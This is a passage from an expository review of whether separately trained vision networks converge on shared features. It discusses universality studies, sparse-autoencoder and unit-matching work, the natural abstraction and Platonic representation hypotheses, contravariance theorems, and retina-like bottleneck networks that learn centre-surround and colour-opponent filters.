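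The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54. To estimate a ceiling for these scores, Mahner and colleagues repeated the factorisation of the same model from different random starts. The median agreement between runs was 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64% of the ceiling. This ceiling is generous because it leaves out the differences that retraining the model would produce. Li and colleagues found large differences of that kind between individual units in late layers, but nobody has measured how much they lower these scores.

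Trained models averaged 0.196. When compared with them, random noise scored 0.030, raw pixels 0.031 and untrained networks 0.047. But untrained networks scored 0.223 when compared with one another, so the evidence for learning is that trained networks share dimensions that untrained ones lack.

### What people see in the dimensions

Mahner and colleagues chose 1,059 representative dimensions and showed online participants the 64 images with the highest loadings on each, with at most one image per category. Participants judged whether the images shared an object or concept, a visual property such as colour or texture, both, or neither.

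Among the least universal dimensions, 78% had no property that most raters could identify, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% showed a concept, either alone or with a visual property. A dimension of prepared food had a universality score of 0.30, and one of green plants scored 0.29. A dimension of round, dial-like objects, which raters called visual, scored 0.15, and one of unrelated pictures scored 0.01.

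The distinction between interpretable and uninterpretable dimensions is more reliable than the finer labels. When the team split the raters in half, the two groups typically agreed on the majority label in 77% of splits for uninterpretable dimensions, but in only 43% for conceptual dimensions and 35% for mixed ones. However, a check without raters supports the finer distinction. Features computed from the category names predicted universal dimensions much better than model-specific ones (predictability and universality had a correlation of 0.62), while simple image statistics such as contrast and colour showed no such relation.

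In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation in loadings was between object categories. In the least universal tenth, about 71% was between photographs of the same category, so these dimensions depend more on things like viewpoint, colour and texture.

One would expect to find categories in a classifier's second-to-last layer, so the team repeated the analysis at three earlier depths. Average universality was higher there, at 0.377 near the input and 0.349 halfway through. Raters called only 3% of the early dimensions conceptual, but at every depth the more universal dimensions were easier to interpret. Models therefore share concepts mainly in late layers, although they agree more in earlier ones.

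Dimensions found in only one model contribute about as much to its similarity structure as universal ones. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining 49 reproduced the model's similarity matrix. The loss was almost unrelated to the dimension's universality, with a correlation of 0.01 over all dimensions and a median correlation of 0.08 within models. A few universal dimensions may be enough to match fMRI data, as in Chen and Bonner's test, but they are far from enough to describe the network.

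### Monkeys' neurons and people's judgments

Two macaques had viewed the same 22,248 photographs while electrodes recorded from IT. Mahner and colleagues used each model's 50 dimensions to predict the activity at 298 reliable recording sites. They also used about 4.6 million judgments in which people picked the odd one out of three objects.

Models with more universal dimensions predicted both sets of data better. Across the 162 models, average universality had a correlation of 0.74 with accuracy in predicting IT activity and 0.76 with accuracy in predicting human choices. These correlations compare models and don't measure how accurate the predictions were. The average correlation between predicted and recorded IT activity was 0.355, while the median noise ceilings were 0.71 and 0.83 in the two monkeys.

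The team made a more direct comparison within each model by splitting its dimensions at the median universality into 25 universal and 25 model-specific ones. The universal half predicted IT better. It also predicted human choices better, though its accuracy was only 0.42, compared with 0.37 for the model-specific half and 0.33 for guessing.

The correlation across models between universality and brain prediction may come partly from groups of models that are unusual in several ways. The set includes 25 networks from Taskonomy, a benchmark with narrow tasks such as removing noise from an image, and all of them have low universality. If they also predict brains poorly, they would strengthen the correlation but provide little evidence that it holds among the other models.

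Among untrained networks, universality had a correlation of 0.67 with the prediction of human choices, even though the networks' accuracy was barely above chance. Its correlation with IT prediction was only 0.06. So part of the link between universality and human judgments might not depend on learning, though the link with IT seems to.

The team also compared nine models before and after other researchers had trained them further to reproduce human similarity judgments. The extra training raised universality in eight of the nine, from an average of 0.203 to 0.258, and improved the prediction of both IT and human choices. This is better evidence than a correlation between different models, because each model's architecture stayed the same. But the models were trained to be more human-like rather than more universal, so the result doesn't show that making a model more universal would make it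 more like a brain.

### The architecture test

Mahner and colleagues report that architecture doesn't explain universality. They averaged each model's 50 scores and compared 64 models trained to classify ImageNet: 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, 6 MLP-Mixers and 3 hybrids. The differences between the four groups were not statistically significant ($p=0.33$ after correction for multiple tests). The effect size $\omega^2$, which estimates the share of variation between models associated with their group, was 0.07 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.29).

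The data are compatible with anything from no effect, at the lower end of that interval, to architecture explaining more than a quarter of the variation in average universality, at the upper end. (The estimate can fall slightly below zero because of its bias correction.) Without the correction for multiple tests, the same result would have $p\approx0.07$. It is therefore weak evidence against an effect, and strong evidence would be unlikely with only six and three models in the smallest groups.

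A larger sample would narrow the interval but wouldn't solve a more basic problem. Two groups of networks can have the same average universality without having the same dimensions. Suppose there are ten convolutional networks and ten transformers. If every dimension has an agreement of 0.38 with its partner in each of the 19 other networks, both groups have an average universality of 0.38. If agreement is instead 0.8 between networks of the same kind and 0 between the two kinds, both averages are still $9\times0.8/19\approx0.38$, even though the convolutional networks and transformers share no dimensions.

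Such an extreme split is unlikely in the real data. Convolutional networks outnumber transformers by about two to one in the full set, so if models agreed only with others of their own kind, and equally well in both kinds, convolutional networks would have scored about twice as high. Mahner and colleagues also recomputed the scores using only models from other architecture classes, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the originals. Much of what is universal must therefore be shared across architectures. But a correlation compares rankings, so agreement may still have dropped when models of the same class were left out. All these results fit a partial split, in which some dimensions are common to all models and others are typical of one class.

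Chen and Bonner's set of 19 architectures gives more direct evidence about shared dimensions, because each dimension's score depends on how well networks with other designs predict it. Some dimensions scored high, so convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-Mixers have some dimensions in common. The plots for different architectures and for different random starts also look alike. But the two sets used different networks and training images, so comparing them doesn't show how much changing the architecture reduces agreement. Measuring that would require training each architecture several times on the same data and comparing agreement within and between architectures for each dimension.

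Mahner and colleagues' test may also hide effects of architecture because of how it groups networks. The convolutional group includes gMLP and gMixer, which mix positions with fully connected layers, and the transformer group includes PoolFormer, which replaces attention with averaging. The test also puts networks with ordinary and depthwise convolution in the same group, so it can't detect a difference between them.

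Universality was unrelated to a model's number of parameters or its accuracy on ImageNet, which is not what one would expect if more capable models converged more. It did vary with the type of training task (effect size 0.60) in a comparison of 23 of the Taskonomy networks, which all have the same architecture and training images. Tasks that involve recognising objects or scenes gave the most universal dimensions, and tasks about flat image properties gave the least.

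### Matching units and concepts directly

The dimensions so far are mathematical summaries of a whole layer. Other researchers have looked for individual units that match across architectures.

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) compared three ResNet-50s, two vision transformers and several image generators. The ResNets and transformers had learned from class labels, captions or images alone. For each pair of units, the team correlated the activation maps across images and across positions within each image. This is stricter than comparing one number per image, because the two units must respond to the same place. They kept pairs in which each unit was among the other's five nearest neighbours. They counted a generator unit as common to all the networks if it had such a partner in every ResNet and transformer.

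About 50 concepts typically emerged for each combination of data and models. In pictures of people holding a fish, they included the head, hand, shirt and fish, as well as contours, shading and skin tone. The first four are the clearest examples of object-level units shared by convolutional networks and transformers. But about 50 concepts is few for networks with thousands of channels, and the method selects the best matches.

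A follow-up, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), counted such units in models of increasing size, all of them transformers. In vision models with about 40,000 to 600,000 units, the number of shared units grew as a power of the total, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so the proportion of units that are shared falls by about 60%. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend. The shared units also became more selective in larger models, while the rest stayed less selective. Dravid and colleagues suggest that a network's most useful features have their own units, while its other features are mixed together in ways that differ between networks. If so, networks may also share some features that don't show up as matching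 units.

Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton used to find the missing curve detectors, can separate such mixtures. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on three transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained to match images with text) and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. It turns the activity of any one network into a short list of active features, then reconstructs the activity of all three from that list. This favors features that help reconstruct several networks' activity. Because all three networks are transformers, the work can't show whether the same features appear in convolutional networks.

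Of the 6,144 features, more than 1,000 were active about equally often in all three networks. They ranged from colours to dog faces and groups of animals. One responded to curves. This is a first sign that curve detectors don't need convolution, although the evidence is example images rather than tuning curves. DINOv2 responded more strongly than the others to large curves. It also had its own features for converging perspective lines and the top faces of boxes, while SigLIP had features that responded to both a star and the printed word "star".

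The features used most in reconstruction were also most often active in all three networks at once, with a correlation of 0.63. Some of this correlation is built in, because a feature that is active often has more chances to coincide across networks and also scores higher on the importance measure. This weakens the apparent conflict with Mahner and colleagues, who found that universal dimensions were no more important than others.

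Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate autoencoder on each network. Between 23% and 38% of the joint features had a close counterpart in these separate autoencoders. They take the rest as evidence that joint training discovers features that separate training misses. However, their baseline was random vectors rather than a second autoencoder trained on the same network, so some of the mismatch could be ordinary variation between two runs of the method.

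### Human-chosen images and labels

All these networks learned from photographs that people took, usually of things people care about, and many learned from labels that people wrote. People also chose the test images. THINGS consists of photographs of nameable objects, sorted by name. If most models learn to separate dogs from cars, dimensions for dogs and cars will recur, and human raters will recognise them. Convergence would then come from similar training data and might tell us little about vision in general.

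The results for training tasks support part of this objection. On the same images, networks trained to recognise objects had more universal dimensions than networks trained to remove noise. This may be partly because universality is relative to the models being compared, and many of the 162 models are object classifiers. A set of mostly denoising networks might give different universal dimensions.

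Labels can't be the whole explanation, because DINOv2 learned without any and still shares many features with a classifier trained on them. Among ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet images without labels, those that learned to match altered copies of the same image had somewhat higher universality than those trained on tasks such as detecting rotation, although the difference was not significant after correction. Macaques offer a better test, since nobody taught them the categories. When Mahner and colleagues controlled for how closely each model's dimensions follow the categories, the correlation between universality and IT prediction hardly changed, from 0.74 to 0.76, while the correlation with human judgments fell from 0.76 to 0.58. Category structure therefore explains some of the match to people's choices but apparently not the match to monkeys' neurons.

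The choice of images is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the monkeys and the models saw the same photographs. When Mahner and colleagues replaced THINGS with ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered scenes and from unusual angles, the ranking of models stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.81, but both collections consist of everyday objects. Thasarathan and colleagues went a little further and applied their autoencoder to textures and celebrities' faces. For DINOv2, the share of variance it reconstructed was 0.77 on ImageNet, 0.69 on textures and 0.75 on faces. For the ViT trained with labels, the share fell from 0.59 on ImageNet to 0.46 on textures and 0.45 on faces.

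Chen and Bonner, and Mahner and colleagues, each examined only four networks that had the same architecture and objective but different training sets. Chen and Bonner found that even these networks shared some dimensions strongly, and that those were again the most brain-like. When Mahner and colleagues compared each network with the other 162 models, average universality was 0.056 for the network trained only on faces, 0.086 for scenes, and 0.102 and 0.106 for two varied collections of objects. The face collection was more than twice the size of ImageNet, so a shortage of pictures doesn't explain its low score. Training on a narrow range of pictures seems to remove many of the usual dimensions, but four networks are too few to separate the effect of variety from that of resemblance to the other models' training pictures.

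## Why different learners might arrive at the same features

Separately trained networks could share features because of the world they learn from, the tasks they perform or the constraints on their learning. Five hypotheses differ in how much weight they place on each cause. Their predictions are mostly the same for existing networks, which have learned from similar photographs, but diverge for networks of a very different kind.

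### Summaries that the world supplies

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, different learners arrive at similar features because of how the world is structured. Most details of an object matter only close to it. A player across the field needs to know where a football is and how fast it is moving, but not the positions of its atoms. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising the information about a chunk of the world that is relevant "far away". He proposes that such summaries often need only a few numbers, that people's concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and that very different learners arrive at roughly the same ones.

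Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which a summary must carry over from one learner to another. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two things that both learners observe, such as two patches of a photograph. A latent $\Lambda$ is a variable that a learner uses to explain them. It is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

$$\text{Mediation:}\quad P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

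$$\text{Redundancy:}\quad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

Mediation means that, given $\Lambda$, one patch provides no further information about the other. Redundancy means that either patch alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

For example, a set of photographs might show a bicycle that is either red or blue, with unrelated scratches in each patch. The colour is a natural latent, because either patch reveals it and the patches have nothing else in common. "Colour plus the scratches in patch 1" satisfies mediation but not redundancy, since patch 2 doesn't reveal those scratches. If the lighting also varies between photographs, colour alone is no longer a mediator, because each patch carries information about the lighting in the other. Wentworth and Lorell's own example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Distant chunks have the same temperature, and their detailed states are otherwise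 independent.

Their theorem concerns two learners that make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ and whose latents both satisfy mediation. If one learner's latent is natural, it is a function of the other's latent. For example, a learner that uses "colour plus scratches" can recover the colour by ignoring the scratches, because its latent must contain everything the patches have in common, including the colour. The converse also holds. The second learner could use the whole of patch 1 or the whole of patch 2 as its latent, so a variable is guaranteed to be recoverable from that latent only if either patch alone reveals it. Wentworth and Lorell prove approximate versions of both results.

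These conditions don't depend on architecture, so a natural latent should carry over from a convolutional network to one that uses self-attention, as long as both model the images equally well. But the guarantee is weak for the features discussed so far. The function that recovers the latent can be arbitrarily complicated, so the second network may have no unit or direction for it. The theorem also covers only models that predict their observations, which an image classifier doesn't do. And many familiar concepts may not qualify on their own. A head and a tail may each reveal that an animal is a dog, but they also share its breed, fur colour and lighting, so "dog" fails mediation.

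### One statistical model of reality

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their objectives, data and types of input differ. The paper suggests three pressures towards convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A bigger network is more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, and this preference strengthens as they grow. On this view, architecture matters less with scale, because large networks of different designs approach the same optimum.

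Huh and colleagues offer one mathematical version, set in an idealised world of separate events. Each event has exactly one picture and one description, and each picture or description belongs to exactly one event. A contrastive learner, which learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs, then ends up with feature vectors $f$ such that

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}+c$$

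Here $P(a\mid b)$ is the probability of observing $a$ near $b$, and $c$ is a constant. If dogs appear in 1% of observations overall but in 20% of those near a leash, the logarithm is $\log 20\approx3.0$. In this world, the word "dog" occurs near the word "leash" exactly as often as a picture of a dog occurs near a picture of a leash. An image model and a text model therefore arrive at the same dot products. Similarly, in real data on colours, co-occurrence in images and in text gives roughly the same layout of colours as human perception.

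The equation determines only the dot products, so even in the idealised world, two networks could have the same geometry without sharing any edge or curve units.

The one-to-one assumption also fails in the real world. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models, as expected if missing information limits the agreement. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were also more alike. But the agreement between vision and language models reached only 0.16 on a scale up to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference. Gröger and colleagues showed that chance agreement explains part of the apparent growth in global similarity. Mahner and colleagues found that universality was unrelated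 to a vision model's size or accuracy, which also fits the hypothesis poorly.

Some critics accept that different learners arrive at similar features, but not the explanation given for it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) calls the appeal to Plato unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) separates the modest claim that models share a statistical model of their observations from the claim that they recover the structure of reality, and considers the second claim unproven. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers don't yet agree on what the supposed common endpoint is.

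### Hard tasks with few solutions

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in 2024 that the harder a task is, the fewer networks can perform it, and so the more alike those networks must be. They called this the contravariance principle. Huh and colleagues use it to support their first pressure. However, the principle concerns different solutions to the same task, while the Platonic hypothesis also covers networks that learn different tasks.

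In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the principle into theorems about networks that alternate weighted sums with a nonlinear function. Networks A and B are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant converts A's sums into B's without losing information. They are strongly aligned if each unit in A matches a unit in B, apart from a scaling factor. The first theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, then the units that the task uses in the earlier layer must be strongly aligned.

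For example, suppose a layer in network A has two units that compute the sums $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the corresponding units in network B compute $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$. These layers are weakly aligned, but no single units match. Each network then sets its negative sums to zero. As the image changes, A's signal to the next layer bends where $z_1$ or $z_2$ crosses zero, and B's bends where $z_1=-z_2$ or $z_1=z_2$. A linear map can't change where these bends occur, so the networks can't also be weakly aligned at the next layer. Weak alignment at both layers therefore rules out mixtures of this kind.

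In general, the share of A's units that have an exact match in B is at least

$$\frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of units in A's layer and $m$ is the smallest number that a network of that design must use there to perform the task well enough. A unit counts as used if its sum crosses zero on some inputs and the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight. If a layer has 500 units and the task requires 300, at least 60% of them have a match. The number $m$ is also Yamins and Nayebi's measure of how hard the task is.

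This still assumes that the networks are weakly aligned at both layers. A second result, the zippering theorem, derives alignment in earlier layers from weak alignment at the end. It requires minimal networks, which roughly means that the units in a layer don't duplicate each other's work. It can also fail for a vanishingly small fraction of possible weight combinations. Training doesn't pick weights at random, so it could favour these exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it would, but they leave the question open.

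Real networks are never perfectly aligned, and the approximate version of the zippering theorem can be very weak. Its bound on the share of matched units is

$$1-\frac{e^2\prod_\ell L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2 d}$$

where $e$ is the mismatch at the final layer, $\theta$ is the required quality of a match (1 is perfect), and $L_\ell$ limits how much the mismatch can grow from one layer back to the one before. With five steps, $L_\ell=2$ at each, 500 units and $\theta=0.9$, the bound is about $1-205e^2$. It guarantees nothing unless $e$ is below 0.07. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these constants for real networks.

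The theorems apply even when networks differ in depth and width. In transformers, they cover the attention and fully connected parts of each block, but not the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output. A search limited to the residual stream could therefore miss matching units in those parts. The main theorems don't cover convolution, although Yamins and Nayebi expect them to extend to it. The guarantee also depends on the architecture, because $m$ is defined for a fixed design. A task that needs nearly every unit in one architecture may leave many spare in another, and the guarantee then shrinks.

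The theory predicts that units will still match across architectures when the task is hard for both designs and neither has much redundancy. It is unclear whether real image classifiers meet these conditions. In the AlexNet-like networks of Li and colleagues, most fourth-layer units had no close counterpart, even though the design and task were the same. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because linear prediction also worked poorly in that layer, so the networks may not have been weakly aligned. In more recent measurements cited by Yamins and Nayebi, such networks were much closer to linear alignment before each nonlinear step than after it, so it also matters where alignment is measured. Yamins and Nayebi guess that $m/d$ is often moderate or high, but they base this on typical layer widths and the benefits of larger models. Narrowing or pruning a layer until performance drops would measure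 $m/d$ more directly.

### Similar pressures and overlapping constraints

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay by Jan Kulveit, proposes that similar pressures and similar data lead learners to similar abstractions. Under this hypothesis, an abstraction can recur in many systems and still disappear under a different architecture, training pressure or optimisation method. Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, published the essay on the forum LessWrong in May 2026. The terms convergence and contingency come from it.

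Computation uses energy, so every physical learner benefits from compressing what it knows. An atom-by-atom description of an apple has about $10^{25}$ degrees of freedom, but a handful of variables such as position and momentum are often enough. Kulveit therefore expects even aliens to have some approximate notion of an object. If they also live at a similar scale and in similar environments, he expects them to share our categories of solid objects, containers and tools. If they study Earth, he expects them to share our concepts of chairs and promises. The more two learners must have in common to form the same concept, the more easily a change of design could remove that concept. His main example of how concepts depend on architecture is a classifier that receives each image at several resolutions. Its concepts seem closer to human ones than those of standard classifiers.

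The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis of Bosch and colleagues is similar but starts from ecology. An organism's Umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense, understand and act on. A bee's includes ultraviolet light but not red. Constraints such as the animal's body, energy supply and goals shape its Umwelt. For a network, the constraints include its architecture, training data and objective. The hypothesis predicts that two systems' representations should agree where their constraints overlap, so some systems should share some features. It also allows for features that all systems share, which it again explains by overlapping constraints.

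Bosch and colleagues regard many unshared features as adaptations to different needs. This is their main disagreement with the Platonic hypothesis, which they read as treating such features as errors that better training would remove. They doubt that a larger brain and more data would give a bee human representations. They also point out that studies of universality have mostly used convolutional networks and transformers, which they think share many built-in biases. Recurrent networks, or networks whose units lie on a sheet like neurons in the cortex, might form new groups with their own shared features. The essay *An Ontology of Representations* similarly concludes that current models converge on the human-scale world "as filtered through human instruments and theories".

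This flexibility is also a weakness, because researchers can attribute any agreement to overlapping constraints and any disagreement to different ones. The hypothesis is testable only if they say in advance which constraints matter. Bosch and colleagues propose varying the constraints more widely to find out, and ask, for instance, which networks resemble mice and which resemble people. They would expect results like the earlier finding that a shallow network with low-resolution input was the best model of mouse visual cortex.

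### Are natural and convergent abstractions different?

Several readers of Kulveit's essay doubted that his hypothesis differs from the natural abstraction hypothesis. One commented that the convergent evolution of wings and the physical laws that make flight possible are two aspects of the same phenomenon. Another argued that the relevant pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, are nearly universal. If so, they affect every serious learner, and both hypotheses predict the same features.

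Learners in the same world can develop different features when they face different pressures. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood imagines a 6 × 6 grid of pixels in which an agent can turn each pixel black or white. One agent earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another earns points for a white rim and a black centre. If their programs have to be short, the first will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "centre". With unlimited memory, either agent could list the right action for every pixel and use no such concepts. Harwood concludes that when systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar.

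A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis replied that learners don't need similar goals, as long as their goals reward general abilities. The defender argued that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and that narrow agents like Harwood's use different subsets of it. The defender also accepted that the hypothesis would be false if capable, general learners under different pressures failed to converge. At least three observations, derived from this exchange and the definition of a natural latent, would distinguish the two views.

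| Observation | If abstractions are natural | If they are only convergent |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, general learners have different goals and limits | They use largely the same abstractions | They may use different ones |
| Researchers change an architecture in small steps | Features come and go from a discrete set | Features may also change gradually |
| Many networks share a feature that is not even roughly a natural latent of their images | Hard to explain | Unsurprising if the networks share a constraint |

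Existing results don't settle the matter. The Taskonomy networks had the same architecture and training images, but their dimensions were more universal for some tasks than for others. This isn't clear evidence for Kulveit, because the tasks were narrow and so don't meet the defender's condition about general abilities. Testing the last row would mean checking a recurring feature, such as a curve detector, for mediation and redundancy instead of only counting how often it appears.

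Kulveit also points to adversarial examples, where a barely visible change makes a classifier label an apple as a toaster. These are weaker evidence against natural abstractions than they seem. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that both learners agree on how likely each observation is, and its approximate guarantees are averages over those observations. Someone searching for an adversarial example is looking for a rare case that barely affects an average, so a network could have a nearly perfect version of a natural latent on ordinary photographs and still misclassify such an image.

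Alignment researchers care about this failure because they want to direct AI systems using the systems' own concepts. *Convergence of abstractions* suggests that if an AI's model of the world contained an accurate enough representation of human values, developers could build a relatively simple optimiser aimed at that representation. It describes this as far from a sufficient plan, but predicts that it would be easier if the environment determines which abstractions learners form. Kulveit worries that an AI's concept of goodness might match the human one in ordinary situations but stop matching it once a powerful system optimises for that concept. Something similar already happens with standard image classifiers, where an image optimised to look as much like an apple as possible to the classifier no longer matches the human concept of an apple.

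## Narrow channels and depthwise convolution change early filters

If features depend on a learner's constraints, changing a network's design should change its features. Researchers have tested this by forcing the signal through a few channels, much as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain, and by using depthwise convolution, which gives each channel a single spatial filter. With either change, many early filters look like a difference of Gaussians rather than an oriented edge detector.

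### Round filters and oriented filters

A difference of Gaussians is a narrow bell-shaped bump minus a wider one. At a distance $r$ from the centre, its weight is

$$D(r)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_c^2}\,e^{-r^2/2\sigma_c^2}-\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_s^2}\,e^{-r^2/2\sigma_s^2},\qquad \sigma_s>\sigma_c$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the width of the centre and $\sigma_s$ that of the surround. The weights of each bump add up to 1, so the filter's output is zero on a uniform surface. Near an edge, more of the wide bump than of the narrow one falls on the far side. Suppose the widths are 1 and 2 pixels and the image is 1 on the bright side of an edge and 0 on the dark side. A filter centred one pixel inside the bright side outputs 0.84 − 0.69 = 0.15, and one centred a pixel inside the dark side outputs −0.15. Because the filter is round, the angle of the edge makes no difference.

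Many cells in the retina and the LGN have centre-surround receptive fields of this kind, while most neurons in V1 respond most strongly to a particular orientation. Ordinary image classifiers seem to learn oriented filters in their first layer, without a centre-surround stage before them.

### A network with an optic nerve

Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, asked whether the narrowness of the optic nerve could explain the difference. They built a convolutional network in two parts. The "retina" had two layers, the first with 32 channels and the second, its output, with between 1 and 32. The "cortex" had up to four convolutional layers of 32 channels each, followed by two fully connected layers. They trained both parts together to classify greyscale versions of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs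 in ten classes, and trained each design ten times. To map a unit's receptive field, they calculated how slightly brightening each pixel of a blank image would change the unit's output.

With 32 channels at the retina's output, its receptive fields were mostly oriented. With 4, 2 or 1 channels, they were centre-surround, and mostly oriented fields appeared in the next layer, the first of the cortex. This held for every depth of cortex except zero, where the shapes varied from run to run. When the team added a second narrow layer to represent the LGN, both narrow layers developed centre-surround fields, and oriented fields again appeared in the next wide layer.

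The oriented units were also wired as Hubel and Wiesel proposed for simple cells, with each unit taking input mainly from centre-surround units in a row along its preferred edge.

A convolutional channel is a cell type copied to every position, so reducing the number of channels reduces both cell types and cells. To separate these effects, Lindsey and colleagues let every retinal unit have its own weights while keeping the number of units low. Centre-surround fields still emerged, so they seem to result from the limit on the number of cells rather than cell types. The units also fell into two groups, one excited by light in the centre and the other by darkness, like the ON and OFF cells of retinas.

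One explanation is that round (centre-surround) filters lose less information than oriented ones. A single oriented channel passes on edges near one angle but discards those at right angles to it, and no later layer can recover them. Replacing it with a centre-surround channel keeps edges at all angles, which a wide later layer can then sort by orientation.

### Narrow signals and narrow errors

A later experiment suggests that this explanation is wrong, or at least incomplete. Standard backpropagation sends the output error backwards through the network's own connections, so a narrow passage also limits the error signal that reaches the retina. Hanut and Kadmon (2025), in *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*, separated the narrow passage from the limit on the error signal by giving the error its own backward connections and controlling how many independent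 values they could carry.

| Passage from retina to cortex | Error signal reaching the retina | Receptive fields at the retina's output |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | Full | Oriented |
| Narrow | Restricted | Centre-surround |
| Wide | Restricted | Centre-surround |
| Narrow | Full | Oriented |

In the last row, the error travelled directly from the second-to-last layer to the retina, bypassing the narrow passage, and round filters did not appear. They should have appeared if preserving information required them, so the shape of the receptive fields depended on the path the error took.

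The 2025 experiment weakens the optic-nerve explanation but doesn't offer another biological one. Hanut and Kadmon point out that there is no evidence that error signals travel from the cortex or thalamus back to the retina, and that researchers think retinal receptive fields develop without supervision. Lindsey and colleagues treat training as a stand-in for natural selection, which doesn't send errors through the optic nerve either.

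Centre-surround fields can also arise without a classification task. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work in which efficient coding of noisy images, with a penalty on firing, produced them, although the team couldn't reproduce this in its own network. Ocko, Lindsey and colleagues applied a similar principle to natural films in *The emergence of multiple retinal cell types through efficient coding* to explain why the retina has several cell types. But real retinas may compress less than such theories predict. Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2025) found in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* that the gaze shifts typical of a species can make ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, fire in correlated ways, which a model trained on still photographs can't capture.

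### Shallow cortex, specialised retina

Lindsey and colleagues also varied the depth of the cortex while keeping the passage narrow. With a deeper cortex, the retina's output became closer to a plain weighted sum of the pixels. In the deepest networks with a single channel, a linear model explained about 90% of the variance in the retina's output. The team could also reconstruct the original image more accurately from these retinas' output.

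With a shallow cortex, the retina's output was more nonlinear and kept less of the image, but a simple classifier could separate the ten classes from it more easily. Separating classes such as trucks and frogs takes several nonlinear steps. If the cortex has few layers, the retina has to do some of these steps, and it discards details that don't help with the task. With a deeper cortex, the network does better when the retina passes on as much of the image as possible. Without a narrow passage, this trend did not hold, and the retina was most linear with one cortical layer.

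Animal retinas may follow a similar pattern. In primates, which devote much of their cortex to vision, midget cells make up about half of all ganglion cells and more than 95% of those in the central retina. These cells respond roughly linearly. In mice, the most common ganglion cell is the W3 cell, a nonlinear detector that may warn of predators overhead.

However, W3 cells make up only 13% of the mouse's ganglion cells, and mice also have cells that respond almost linearly. Primates also have nonlinear cells, called parasol cells. Lindsey and colleagues therefore call for recordings of complete ganglion-cell populations from different species viewing the same scenes. Their model is also far simpler than a retina. Its narrow versions have one to four cell types, while real retinas have 20 to 30. The detectors in its shallow networks help classify objects rather than detect hawks.

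### Colour opponency

Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, extended the experiment to colour. They trained 2,490 networks, most of them on small colour photographs, and tested every unit with 360 hues and striped patterns. A unit counted as colour opponent if some hues raised its output above its response to a black image and others lowered it below that level. They defined spatial opponency the same way, using the stripes.

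In networks with a narrow passage, almost all units at the retina's output were opponent for both colour and space. Most units in the next layer were opponent for neither, but opponency returned in the layer after that. The layers differed much less in networks with a wide passage. Narrow networks also had a simpler colour code, in which units mostly contrasted the red, green and blue input channels. Wide, shallow networks had more units tuned to particular hues, such as orange-red.

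These results support the claim that a narrow passage organises the layers, but not the specific claim about round filters. Oriented filters are spatially opponent too, so the test can't distinguish them from centre-surround ones. Harris and colleagues show four units from a network with a four-channel passage. Based on the greyscale model, these units should have centre-surround fields, but three look more like edge filters, although the maps are noisy enough to dispute this. The drop in opponency one layer later may also be partly due to how opponency is defined. These networks' outputs can't fall below zero, so most V1-like edge detectors would count as opponent only if they had some output for a black image.

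Several controls show how much the results depend on the training images. Randomly shuffling each image's colour channels removed most of the colour opponency but left spatial opponency. Colour opponency was weak in networks trained on photographs of house numbers, where colour hardly helps. Converting the images to a colour space with opponent axes barely changed the pattern across layers. On ImageNet, the layers became only partly organised, and only with the narrowest passages, but those networks reached just 5% to 20% accuracy, so this result is weak evidence about networks that learn the task well.

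The resemblance to primate colour vision is also weaker than it first seemed. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2019) reported that the main colour axis was red against green, as in many primate cells. The 2020 analysis instead found green against magenta, the contrast between the green channel and the other two. This suggests that the axis comes partly from the way digital images store colour.

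### The weights in a depthwise layer

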